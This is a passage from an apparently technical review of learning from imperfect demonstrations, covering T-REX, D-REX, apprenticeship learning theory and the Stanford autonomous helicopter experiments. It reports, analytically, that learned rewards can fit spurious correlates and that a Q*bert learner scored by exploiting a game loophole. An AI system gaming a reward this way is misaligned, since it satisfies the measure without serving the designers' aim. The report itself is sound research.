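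Ranking demonstrations may not require a judge if the expert is improving. Brown and colleagues ranked later recordings of the robots in training above earlier ones. The best Hopper demonstrations in three sets covered 3.7, 5.4 and 8.0 units, while the learner covered 10.7, 11.4 and 11.2. The same idea could work for a new driver, provided that she improves from week to week and nothing else changes at the same time.

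That last condition matters because the network can learn to reward anything that correlates with the ranking. If a driver's later recordings are all from summer, a reward for dry roads and bright light would fit the order quite well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, and found that irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state can all make it worse. Optimising such a reward typically took the policy into situations outside the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

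### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) dispenses with human rankings by making bad demonstrations on purpose:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. Run that policy with different amounts of noise, so that with probability ε it takes a random action instead of its own.
3. Rank the resulting recordings by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
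4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX, and optimise it.

For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels from 2% to 100% and ran the policy 20 times at each. The comparison should reveal what the expert cares about. If collisions become more common as the noise increases, they are probably bad. If the colour of passing cars stays the same, it probably doesn't matter. (Step 2 is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean putting a car under the control of a policy that acts at random.)

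This assumes that the cloned policy is better than a random one and that more noise makes it worse. In the experiments, average scores fell almost steadily as noise increased. Brown and colleagues give a proof that assumes, for simplicity, that the cloned policy is equally likely to choose the right action in every state. If that probability is β and there are many possible actions, the share of wrong actions is 1 − β(1 − ε). For β = 0.6, this share rises from 40% without noise to 70% when half the actions are random.

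The assumption of equal accuracy fails for the driver in fog. She correctly keeps the long gap 90% of the time in clear conditions but only 40% of the time in fog. A random choice between two actions is right half the time, so adding noise to a copy of her makes it worse in clear weather and better in fog. The copy's overall accuracy still falls from 85% to 50%, so the ranking looks sound. But the car follows more closely in fog in the higher-ranked recordings, so a reward network that can tell fog from clear weather will tend to reward following closely in fog. Adding noise can expose an expert's random mistakes, but it makes her consistent mistakes look intentional.

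D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On Hopper, its return averaged 2,072, against 1,168 for the best demonstration. The standard deviation was 1,574, so individual runs probably ranged from early falls to returns far above the expert's best. GAIL, which only tries to match the expert's behaviour, averaged 2,700 on the same task with less than half the standard deviation. On HalfCheetah, D-REX scored 973, against 188 for the best demonstration.

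The results for the seven games are below. In the "survival reward" control experiment, Brown and colleagues gave an agent one point for every time step and no information from the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Survival reward | Expert's worst game | D-REX's worst game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 | 900 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 | 17 | 62 |
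| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 | 37 | 152 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | −5 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 | 575 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 | 320 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 | 190 | 575 |

In six of the seven games, the learner's worst result was better than the expert's, which is encouraging for safety. The exception was Pong, where on average the expert won by 3.7 points and the learner lost by 9.5. In its worst Pong game, the learner lost by 21 points, the largest possible margin. Brown and colleagues don't report worst results for the Hopper, where they would be most interesting because the spread is large.

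The survival reward was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so beating the expert in those games doesn't show that a learner has inferred what the expert was trying to do. D-REX did better still. The survival reward was useless in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing, so those two games are better evidence that the noisy recordings contain information about the task.

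For each game, Brown and colleagues also gave D-REX four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without them, the learner sometimes stayed on the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. They admit that this builds in some knowledge of the task. It is usually safe to assume that doing nothing is bad in a video game, but a car sometimes needs to stand still.

### Did the learner outperform anyone at Q*bert?

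The most striking scores in both sets of experiments are from Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour, while enemies give chase. The T-REX learner learned to score repeatedly by getting an enemy called Coily to jump off the edge, which no demonstration showed. Brown and colleagues say that D-REX exploits "a known loophole in the game" that allows almost unlimited points.

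Whether this counts as outperforming the expert depends on the true reward, which depends on what the expert was trying to achieve. Here the experts were agents being trained to score points, and by that standard the learner outperformed them by a factor of more than 20. Whether it outperformed the human novices is less clear, because they may have wanted to complete levels as well as score points. If so, a learner that repeats one trick instead of completing levels is only exploiting the score.

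Even for the artificial experts, the result is poor evidence that the method inferred an aim. The reward that T-REX learned for Q*bert predicted the scores of unseen games badly, although the learner's own score was very high. The survival reward also led to 17,074 points. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes an agent that found bugs in this game without any demonstrations, using an evolutionary method trained directly on the score. In one set of runs, agents of this type averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050.

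Brown and colleagues therefore exclude Q*bert from D-REX's average improvement over the best demonstration, which is 39% across the other games. In driving, the equivalent of the game's score would be a measure that someone designed, and such measures also have loopholes. Under the hand-set weights in the first driving example, a driver scored higher by hitting a car than by swerving onto the shoulder.

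### Experts limited by their controls

Some experts know exactly what to do but have poor tools for demonstrating it. A person who steers a robot arm with a joystick may have to move it along one axis at a time, even though the arm can move along all of them at once. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the demonstrations in such cases end at the goal and that the learner has actions the expert lacked.

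One method learns how close each state is to the goal without using the expert's actions. A state that the expert reached n steps before the end gets the value δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal has a value of 1, a state 16 steps away has 0.44, and a state 32 steps away has 0.19. The reward for a move is the increase in this value. Later rewards count for less, so a quicker route is better.

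A shortcut goes through states the expert never visited. An earlier version of the approach trained the network to give all such states a value near zero, which discouraged the learner from taking shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead look for states on the learner's own path where the network's estimate has low uncertainty, meaning that it barely changes when they run the network several times with random parts switched off. They give the states between two such points values between those two estimates. For instance, if a new path starts at a state worth 0.19 and ends at the goal, the state halfway along it gets 0.44.

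In a simple grid, the expert could move only horizontally and vertically and took 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally and took 25.2 on average, close to the best possible 24. None of the comparison methods beat the expert. In a maze where the expert could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the learner needed 103 steps, compared with 264 for the expert. The earlier version without the in-between values needed 113, so most of that gain came from the goal-based reward and the stronger acceleration.

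Li and colleagues then trained a policy in simulation, using 550 joystick demonstrations of picking up a cube, and moved it to a real robot arm. The arm finished the task in 12 seconds. With a policy trained by behaviour cloning, it took 100 seconds, because that policy reproduced the slow, one-axis movements in the demonstrations.

The method needs a task with a clear end state, and it can be sensitive to its settings. With ten rounds of initial training instead of two, the learner in the grid took 33.5 steps, slightly more than the expert.

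It also treats all slowness in the demonstrations as a limitation. Li and colleagues say that their simulated limits represent cases where people restrict a robot's controls for safety and reliability. In those cases the expert may want the low speed, and judging the learner by its finishing time would reward it for ignoring that preference. A driver who keeps to 30 miles per hour because her car can go no faster produces the same recordings as one who does it to protect pedestrians.

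### Sorting good behaviour from bad

Large driving datasets come from many people, and usually nobody has ranked them. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the fact that some people drive better than others. They assume that each expert's recordings mix good and bad behaviour in an unknown proportion, and that all the experts share the same good policy and the same bad one.

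Their method trains a classifier to guess which expert each state-action pair came from. Suppose two experts supply equal amounts of data, one 90% good and the other 10% good. Nine in ten good pairs then come from the first expert and nine in ten bad pairs from the second, so a pair's likely source indicates its quality. Since the proportions are unknown, the method starts with random values and alternates between scoring the pairs and re-estimating the proportions. A learner then trains with the scores as its reward, while the method keeps updating them using the learner's own behaviour. Pan and colleagues see this as an advantage over T-REX and D-REX, which fix the reward before the learner starts training on it.

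This separates two kinds of behaviour but can't establish which is good. Similarly, recordings of a driver can't rule out that the driver is trying to crash and failing. Pan and colleagues solved this by asking a person to check five pairs, and found that checking one worked about as well.

They tested the method on simulated robots with six artificial experts, whose recordings they put together from a fully trained policy and a poor one. In one test the share of good data ranged from 10% to 90%, and in the other from 5% to 15%. The best expert's return here is the average of the two policies' returns, weighted by her share of good data:

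| Robot | Share of good data | Experts' average | Best expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10–90% | 4,016 | 6,216 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 10–90% | 9,989 | 14,756 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 10–90% | 191 | 310 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 10–90% | 3,097 | 5,130 | 3,959 |
| Ant | 5–15% | 1,816 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 5–15% | 5,222 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 5–15% | 71 | 86 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5–15% | 1,063 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

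When the experts varied widely, the learner beat their average on three of the four robots but never beat the best expert. When all the experts were poor, it beat the best one every time. It never reached the return of the good policy, which was 6,766 for Ant and 15,948 for HalfCheetah. The method finds good behaviour that is already in the data, whereas T-REX tries to surpass that behaviour. On HalfCheetah with widely varying experts, the method sorted the recordings almost perfectly, so the learner's low return there must come from the later stage, when it trains on the scores.

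Real experts are also unlikely to divide neatly into one good policy and one bad one. The driver in fog has one policy that is good in some places and bad in others. If every driver in the data follows too closely in fog, the data contains little good behaviour in fog for any method to find.

The method also needs an estimate of the share of good data, which the demonstrations don't provide. During training, it keeps a set of the best-looking pairs as examples of good behaviour, and Pan and colleagues set the size of this set to the true share. In the test with poor experts, that share was 10%. When they set the size to 20% for Ant, the learner's return fell from 5,932 to 1,757, just below the experts' average. Setting it to 5% barely lowered the return, so a low guess is safer when the true share is unknown.

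## How demonstrations can replace exploration of unknown dynamics

Nearly all the learners described so far either knew the dynamics or could practise in a simulator without limit. A learner with neither has to find out what its actions do. It can try them, or it can learn from demonstrations, which record both what the expert did and what happened next. In their 2005 paper, Abbeel and Ng use demonstrations only to learn the dynamics. The designers supply the reward, so the method involves no IRL, and the learner doesn't have to work out which of the expert's actions were mistakes.

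### Exploring on purpose

They wanted to replace E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), an algorithm from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). With high probability, E3 finds a near-optimal policy after a number of actions polynomial in the number of states and in how far ahead the reward matters. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs held only in the limit of infinite experience.

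E3 keeps a list of known states, in which it has tried every action often enough to trust its estimates of where they lead. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* sets out a simple version, which knows in advance how good the optimal policy is:

1. In an unknown state, take the action that you have tried least often there.
2. In a known state, compute the best policy that uses only the known part of the model. If it is close to optimal, stop.
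3. Otherwise, spend some time following a policy that tries to reach an unknown state.

The third step makes E3 efficient. Suppose a door opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and any mistake sends the learner back to the start. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. E3 returns to the furthest point it has reached and tries what it hasn't tried there, so the number of attempts it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. A demonstration can reduce that number further. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about the 2005 paper, points out that a novice might memorise such a sequence after seeing it once.

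E3 would steer a helicopter into states with unknown dynamics, which include most of the ways to crash. Abbeel and Ng write that in a chemical plant, this kind of exploration might well cause an explosion. Later variants of E3 switch less explicitly between exploring and exploiting, but they still tend to explore heavily at the start.

Abbeel and Ng's first helicopter crash happened while a human pilot was exploring by hand. He moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to find the helicopter's limits, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

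### Fly, fail, refit

Their algorithm never tries to reach unknown states. It assumes that the learner knows everything about the MDP except the dynamics, and it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task a number of times. Record the states and actions, and average the returns.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the recordings so far.
3. Compute a policy that is close to the best one in this model, under the given reward.
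4. Run that policy several times on the real system. Record these trials too, and average their returns.
5. If the average is at least the expert's average minus α/2, stop. Otherwise, add the new recordings to the data and go back to step 2.

Here α is the shortfall the designers are willing to accept. The return is the undiscounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon.

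If the number of states is finite, the learner fits the model by counting how often each action in a state led to each next state. If the car slid 5 of the 50 times the driver braked on a wet road, the estimated chance of sliding is 10%. For continuous systems such as helicopters, Abbeel and Ng assume that the next state is a weighted sum of the control inputs and known features of the current state, plus random noise. The learner finds the weights by regression.

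Suppose the driver takes a bend at 40 miles per hour, and the model wrongly predicts that the tyres would still grip at 60. The best policy in the model takes the bend at 60, and the car runs wide. The recording shows how much grip there is at 60, so the next model predicts the slide and the next policy slows down. The learner learns something about the car's limits, as an exploring learner would, but it tried 60 only because its model predicted that the tyres would grip.

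Abbeel and Ng prove that, given enough trials, the algorithm very probably stops after a limited number of rounds with a policy whose return is at most α below the expert's. In the finite case, the limit on rounds is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon, the largest possible reward, 1/α and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For linear systems, the limit depends on the number of dimensions instead of the number of states.

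### Why the failures run out

The proof rests on the Simulation Lemma, which says how far a model can misjudge a policy. Take a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions:

- For every pair in the set, the model's probabilities for the next state are within ε of the true ones. (The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.)
- When policy π runs on the real system, it stays within the set for the whole trial with probability at least 1 − η.

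Let U(π) be the policy's true expected return and Û(π) its expected return in the model. Then

|U(π) − Û(π)| ≤ H²εR_max + ηHR_max,

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step. The first term covers small errors within the set. At each of the H steps, the model goes astray with probability at most ε, and going astray changes the return by at most HR_max. The second term covers trials that leave the set, which happen with probability at most η and can also change the return by at most HR_max. With H = 10, R_max = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the model's estimate is within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 10.

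The lemma puts no condition on the model outside the set. A model can therefore be used to evaluate the driver's policy accurately even if it contains no information about what happens on the hard shoulder, as long as she rarely drives there.

The recordings make the model accurate for the state-action pairs the expert visits, so it predicts her return about correctly. The planner could have chosen her policy, so the policy it did choose must have a predicted return about as high or higher. If that policy then does clearly worse than hers on the real system, the model must have overestimated its return. By the lemma, the policy must have a real chance of visiting state-action pairs that the model gets wrong, and running it produces data about those pairs. After enough visits, the estimate for a pair becomes accurate. The number of pairs is finite, so the learner can't keep failing forever.

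With H = 10, R_max = 1 and α = 1, the model overestimates the value of every policy that fails the test by at least 0.125. Each trial of such a policy has at least a 1 in 160 chance of visiting a state-action pair whose estimated transition probabilities are off by more than 1/1,600.

New data must also not make the model less accurate in the states the expert visits. In the finite case this is easy to show, because every state-action pair has its own estimate, so recordings of skids don't change the estimates for ordinary driving. A linear model uses the same weights everywhere, so data from flights in unusual conditions could in principle distort its predictions for normal ones. Abbeel and Ng show that this is very unlikely, even if an adversary chooses where the extra data come from. Wrong weights fit the expert's recordings worse than the true weights do, so they could be chosen only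 if they fit the later data better by at least as much. The probability of that shrinks exponentially with the size of the difference. The proof assumes that the real system has the same form as the model, so that true weights exist.

The proof also shows why the learner is compared with the expert rather than with the best possible policy. If the model makes a manoeuvre look better than it is, the learner tries it, fails and corrects the model, but if the manoeuvre looks worse than it is, the learner never tries it and the error can remain. Reinforcement learning usually needs exploration because a learner that always does what looks best can get stuck this way. The demonstrations prevent this for the expert's own policy, since what she has shown often enough can't look much worse in the model than it is. They don't prevent it for a better policy that she never showed.

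### Fifteen trillion demonstrations

"Polynomial" can still mean enormous. In the finite case, the number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove to be enough for judging the expert's policy to within α/8 is

N ≥ (4096 |S|³ |A| H⁵ R_max³ / α³) · log(32 H² R_max |S|³ |A| / (δα)),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Take a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 10 and R_max = 1, and accept a shortfall of α = 1 with δ = 0.05. The first factor is then about 8.2 × 10¹¹ and the logarithm about 18.7, so the bound asks for about 1.5 × 10¹³ demonstrations. At ten decisions a second, each would last one second, and the expert would need about 485,000 years.

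The bound on failures is just as loose. For the same problem, which has only 20 state-action pairs, it allows up to 7.9 × 10¹² rounds, and the learner would run each policy about 445,000 times to measure its return. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of demonstrations by more than 32.

An engineer can therefore use the theorem to work out what kind of data a learner needs, but not how many flights to plan. Abbeel, Ng and two colleagues later needed at most three rounds on a real helicopter.

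### What a failed trial can cost

The theorem limits how often the learner fails, but a crash counts the same as a slightly clumsy flight. The proof also assumes that the learner can complete all the planned trials of a bad policy, which a helicopter can't do if it crashes on the first.

Abbeel and Ng answer on practical grounds that exploitation policies "tend to be more benign", and that none of the many dozens they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter about as the pilot did before the crash. They also think that clients would rather pay for a series of best attempts than for experiments. A policy that tries to fly well is plausibly safer than one that seeks out the unknown, since it avoids the dangers that the model predicts.

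However, the planner picks whichever policy has the highest predicted return, so it tends to favour policies that the model overrates. The blog post raises a related concern, that the learner computes an approximate policy in an approximate model, and the question of whether a method could combine these two steps. The learner's behaviour also depends on what the model predicts where it has no data. If the driver never braked late on ice, counting gives no estimate of what would happen, and the designers have to choose a default. With an optimistic default, a learner that only tries to maximise its return would seek out unfamiliar situations, much as E3 does.

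The algorithm also stops as soon as it performs about as well as the expert. Its final policy may be much better than hers, because the learner is given the correct reward to optimise, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The proof also doesn't cover a learner that continues after matching her.

A bad expert can nevertheless be enough. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng explain that the proof only needs the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones would do, and so would bad demonstrations alone if they "manage to visit good parts of the state space". Suppose a driver takes a different roundabout route to work every day. Over a year her recordings cover every street on the shortest route, although she never drives that route from start to finish. The model is then accurate for it, and a planner that knows the aim is to arrive quickly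 can find it. (The stopping rule would need a higher target than the driver's own average, or the search would end with the first policy that was as slow as she is.)

This way of outperforming the expert does not use IRL. The learner uses her demonstrations only to learn the dynamics and does not infer the reward from them.

Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, extend the approach to other kinds of model, using an expert whose recordings show rewards as well as transitions. They connect it to two established definitions of learnability. In the first, the learner may make only a limited number of wrong predictions. In the second, called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), the learner must never predict wrongly, but may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times. The 2005 proof uses the first kind of argument, because it counts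 mistakes and doesn't need the learner to recognise in advance where its model is wrong. E3 does need this, to choose where to explore.

### When the reward is unknown as well

Syed and Schapire sketch a way to learn when neither the reward nor the dynamics is known, using only recordings of the expert.

Syed and Schapire (2007) fit a model to recordings of the expert and keep only the state-action pairs that the expert visited most often. In the model, every other action leads to a "dead state". This makes the model pessimistic, so planning in it favors actions the expert took often. They then run MWAL, their algorithm for an unknown reward, in this model as if it were the real system.

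The artificial state that stands for everything unknown comes from E3. E3 plans to reach this state when it explores, which can make it reckless, whereas Syed and Schapire's learner is cautious because it plans to avoid the state.

Syed and Schapire state that, with enough demonstrations, using this model adds only an amount proportional to ε to the error in MWAL's guarantee. The number they give is of the order of

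(|S|³|A| / 8ε³) · ln(|S|³|A| / δε) + |S||A| · ln(2|S||A| / δ).

For 10 states, 2 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3.2 million, ignoring unspecified constant factors. An action counts as familiar in a given state after about 25,000 visits, again up to a constant factor.

That number is far smaller than the one in the 2005 theorem, though the two aren't directly comparable, and the learner needs no trials of its own. But the learner can hardly do anything the expert didn't do. If an expert always takes the same action in the same state, only that action is familiar there. Every other action leads to the dead state, so the learner can do no better than copy her. An erratic expert leaves the learner more freedom. The driver who keeps a long gap in fog 40% of the time and follows closely the other 60% has shown what happens in both cases, so the learner can choose between them.

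The loss of freedom affects MWAL's guarantee of outperforming the expert. In the earlier example, policy C was better than the expert on both speed and smoothness. If C depends on a manoeuvre that she never performs, her recordings don't show where it leads, and no method could guarantee the gain from the recordings alone. Caution about the dynamics preserves the guarantee of doing about as well as the expert, but it can remove most of the room for improvement.

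### Helicopters that fly upside down

The Stanford group tested these ideas on radio-controlled helicopters about 1.4 metres long, built for competition aerobatics. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used the 2005 procedure to fly flips, rolls and two kinds of "funnel", in which the helicopter circles sideways with its tail or nose pointing at the centre.

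They also tried to infer the reward with the 2004 algorithm. The reward had 24 features, including the squared errors in position and the squared changes in the controls. But the weights the algorithm produced along the way were often unsafe to fly. So they chose the weights by hand, adjusting those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For example, the first flip controller oscillated and the pilot's flips didn't, so they increased the penalty for rapid changes in the controls.

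In the 2004 simulated driving experiment, early guesses at the reward could produce terrible driving without doing any harm. On a real machine each guess is a risk, so in the helicopter work, people who understood helicopters took over guessing the reward.

Specifying the flight path was also difficult. A controller needs a target position, speed and angle for every moment, in a combination that a real helicopter can achieve. The group drew up such paths by hand for flips and rolls, with moderate success, but failed repeatedly with the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground.

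Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, inferred the path from the pilot's flights instead. None of these flights was perfect, but they had different flaws. Averaging them doesn't work, because the pilot flies some parts faster on one day than on another, and because the average of several possible paths may be physically impossible. Their method treats each flight as a noisy recording of one hidden path that the pilot intended to fly. It finds this path in stages:

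1. Match the moments of each flight to moments on the hidden path, at first by simply spreading them out evenly.
2. Estimate the hidden path from the matched flights. A Kalman smoother does this by weighing the recordings against a model of how the helicopter can move.
3. Match the flights to the new path again, letting each one run faster or slower where that improves the fit. The technique, dynamic time warping, comes from speech recognition.
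4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path stops changing.

The method also allows for slow drift from the intended position in each flight, since even experts find it hard to stay in one place during aerobatics. The reward function then penalizes the controller for leaving the inferred path and for how it uses the controls.

The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. No hand-made path for the tic-toc had ever worked, but the helicopter flew the inferred path on the first attempt.

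Like the noise models used in IRL, this method can only remove errors that vary between demonstrations. If the pilot's loops all lean the same way, the inferred loop will lean too. Coates and colleagues therefore added the kind of advice a novice pilot gets, such as that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. Part of any improvement on the pilot came from this advice.

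### How much flying it took

The demonstrations also improved the dynamics model. The group's general model left out the airflow around the helicopter, and during some manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3 g (three times the acceleration due to gravity). Once they had matched the flights to each other, they could fit a separate model for each moment of the manoeuvre. Data from a time t′ counts towards the model for time t with weight

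exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²),

where σ is usually between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from one second away has a weight of 37%, and data from two seconds away has a weight of 2%. The resulting model is accurate near the demonstrated path and may be poor elsewhere, which by the Simulation Lemma is good enough for a controller that stays near the path.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, give the fullest account of the procedure and say that it let them teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. The table combines their figures with those from 2006:

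| Task | Flying by the pilot | Corrections from the learner's own flights |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rolls (2006) | 5 minutes, all of it upright | None needed |
| Funnels (2006) | The same kind of flying, plus demonstrations of funnels | Two rounds |
| Aerobatics and airshows (2010) | 20 minutes for the general model, then about 10 demonstrations per manoeuvre or show, with about 5 good enough to use | Cut the position error in one airshow from 3.29 to 1.75 metres |

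These amounts are tiny compared with the theoretical bounds, partly because the designers already knew most of the physics. They built into the 2006 model the equations of motion and the fact that, once gravity is accounted for, the forces on a helicopter don't depend on its position or orientation. That is why five minutes of upright flight could prepare the learner to fly upside down. It only had to find 18 coefficients and the size of the random noise, whereas the learner in the finite version of the theorem starts with no information about where any action leads.

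The 2005 theorem doesn't strictly cover these flights because it assumes that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues called this "highly unlikely" for their helicopter, but said the procedure worked very well anyway.

### Did the helicopter outperform its pilot?

Coates and colleagues claim that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. The later paper claims, a little more cautiously, that the controllers perform as well as the pilot and often better.

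Most of the evidence is plots comparing the flights with the inferred path. The learner usually follows this path more consistently than the pilot does. But measuring distance from the path favours the learner, because the path is its own target and the pilot never saw it. The measured comparison in the same papers is with the group's earlier controller. During rolls, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position was about 2.3 metres with the new controller, against 4.6 metres with the earlier one.

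The pilot's opinion is better evidence, because he knew what he had been trying to do. He agreed that the controller flew better than he could in his demonstrations. This is as close as possible to a comparison by the true reward, but he was only one judge, and he had also built the helicopters. Ratings from independent judges, such as those who score aerobatic competitions, would have been stronger evidence.

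Funnels have a clearer standard, since a good funnel passes through the same points on every circuit. Over twelve circuits, the helicopter's root-mean-square error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to the 2006 paper, expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most. The computer has this advantage mainly because it corrects the helicopter's course ten times a second without tiring. Inferring what the pilot wanted contributed little, since the aim was already known.

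The helicopter also flew one manoeuvre that the pilot hadn't demonstrated for it, "chaos", which many consider the hardest in aerobatics. The helicopter flips over and over while spinning quickly about its own vertical axis. The learner had seen only flips, so the designers used their understanding of the physics to rewrite the equations and let the controller ignore the spin while it followed the flips. They then added a spin of 320 degrees per second.

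### Who did the exploring

The learner never explored on purpose, but the pilot did. In practice, the method moved part of the exploration to a skilled person, who is much better at judging how far to go but can still get it wrong. For the flips and rolls, the pilot flew five minutes of "frequency sweeps", moving each control back and forth at different speeds to show how the helicopter responds. This data contained no flips or rolls. For the 20 minutes of general data in the later work, he included sudden movements of each control because this reduced the amount of flying required. The crash that Abbeel and Ng describe also happened during manual flying meant to gather information.

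The safety pilot also limited the harm that the learner could do. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while he held down a switch on the transmitter, so he could take over by letting go. The switch probably did more to keep the trials safe than the choice between exploration and exploitation policies, though the theorem includes nothing like it. Such a switch protects against harm only where a person has time to react.

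Some situations are too dangerous even for a careful pilot to explore. If a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can still land it by auto-rotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning during the descent. Large control movements would slow the rotor and could make the helicopter impossible to control, so the pilot made only small, gentle ones while gliding. Abbeel and colleagues gave the model mostly the same coefficients with the engine on or off. The pilot could then make the large movements in powered flight, where they are much safer, and the learner could apply the results to the glide.

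For the final part of the descent, in which the helicopter has to slow down just above the ground, the researchers used the pilot's best demonstration, adjusted to end with no horizontal speed. The helicopter then made 25 landings without power, all gentle and without damage. No autonomous helicopter had done this before. With no failures in 25 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% (at the 95% confidence level), which would be acceptable for a model helicopter but not for one that carries people.

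## How much trial and error later methods still need

The helicopters needed little flying because their designers supplied most of the physics and helped to choose the reward. Most later methods use neural networks and start with much less of this knowledge. A reward inferred from recordings only scores behaviour, so the learner still has to find behaviour that scores well, and if the dynamics are unknown, it has to do so by trial and error. To outperform the expert, it may also have to enter states that the expert never visited, as T-REX's learner did when it used a scoring trick in Q*bert.

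T-REX separates the two stages clearly. Brown and colleagues point out that the first stage, learning a reward from ranked recordings, requires no interaction with the game. In the second stage, the learner played each game for 50 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 230 hours of play, compared with 12 recorded games. D-REX used the same number of frames for each Atari game and a million steps for each simulated robot. A car making ten decisions a second would need about 28 hours on the road to complete a million steps, and for much of that time its policy would not yet be able to drive.

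### Exploring to find out what the expert wants

Sometimes the learner has to explore before it can infer the reward. In an example from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022), an expert recommends a path to a carrot over a path to some treasure. The expert may prefer carrots, or may know that the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that doesn't know how hard each path is can't tell which explanation is right.

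Their algorithm, AceIRL, estimates where its uncertainty about the dynamics and the expert's choices matters most. It goes there, observes what happens and what the expert would do, and updates its estimates. Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

H⁵R²SA/ε²,

ignoring logarithms, where H is the horizon, R the largest reward per step, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and ε the permitted error.

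In a small simulation with four paths, AceIRL needed 10,780 samples, while a learner that explored at random needed 17,840. A learner that could sample any action in any state without travelling there needed only 1,900, so most of the samples the other two used went to reaching informative states. The target was lenient, allowing a shortfall of up to 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. On two other small tasks, random exploration did about as well as AceIRL. AceIRL assumes an optimal expert, so its learner cannot outperform her.

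### A full search in every round

In classical IRL algorithms, including the one from 2004, the learner has to solve a new, full reinforcement learning problem in every round to find the best policy for its latest guess at the reward.

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and each of the roughly one million sequences of choices leads to a different end point. If the guessed reward is zero at all but one end point, the learner may have to try nearly all of them to find the one with the reward. An efficient explorer such as E3 can't avoid this, because its guarantee depends on the number of states, and here there are about two million. In the next round the reward may move to another end point, and the learner would have to search again.

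Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that classical IRL can need exponentially many interactions in the worst case. With |A| actions and T steps, the number grows like |A|ᵀ, even if the learner's shortfall from the expert only has to stay below half the best possible return. They find this strange, since imitating an expert ought to be easier than solving a task from scratch. The expert's recordings already show a good sequence of actions, but the search for a policy ignores them.

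### Starting where the expert has been

Their remedy is to let the learner start practising from states in the recordings. One version works backwards through the task:

1. Start in the states that the expert reached at the last step. Choose a policy for that step that keeps up with the expert even under the least favourable reward.
2. Go back one step. From the states that the expert reached then, try random actions and follow the policies already chosen to the end. Use the results to choose a policy for this step in the same way.
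3. Repeat until the first step.

In the example with 20 choices, the learner settles the last choice first and works backward, comparing only two options each time, so it never has to find the right end point from the start.

The number of interactions for each step of the task is now of the order of T³|A|²/ε², ignoring logarithms, where ε is the error allowed in that step's policy. This grows much more slowly than |A|ᵀ for long tasks, but the learner's return may fall short of the expert's by up to εT², so longer tasks require a smaller ε. With two actions and a total shortfall of at most 1, the bound for the whole task is about 4T⁸ interactions, ignoring constants. For 100 steps, that is 4 × 10¹⁶, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every sequence. For 20 steps, it is about 10¹¹, compared with a million. The proven advantage therefore begins only at around 50 steps.

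The factor T² reflects the same drift that affects behaviour cloning, since the learner has practised only around the expert's states. Still, practice can teach the learner to allow for its own later mistakes, which copying can't do. Suppose a driver always keeps to the middle of three lanes, and the lane on the right ends in a ditch. A cloned policy goes straight, even if it is likely to slip to the right a moment later. A learner that has practised with its own later slips learns to move left first, to leave some margin.

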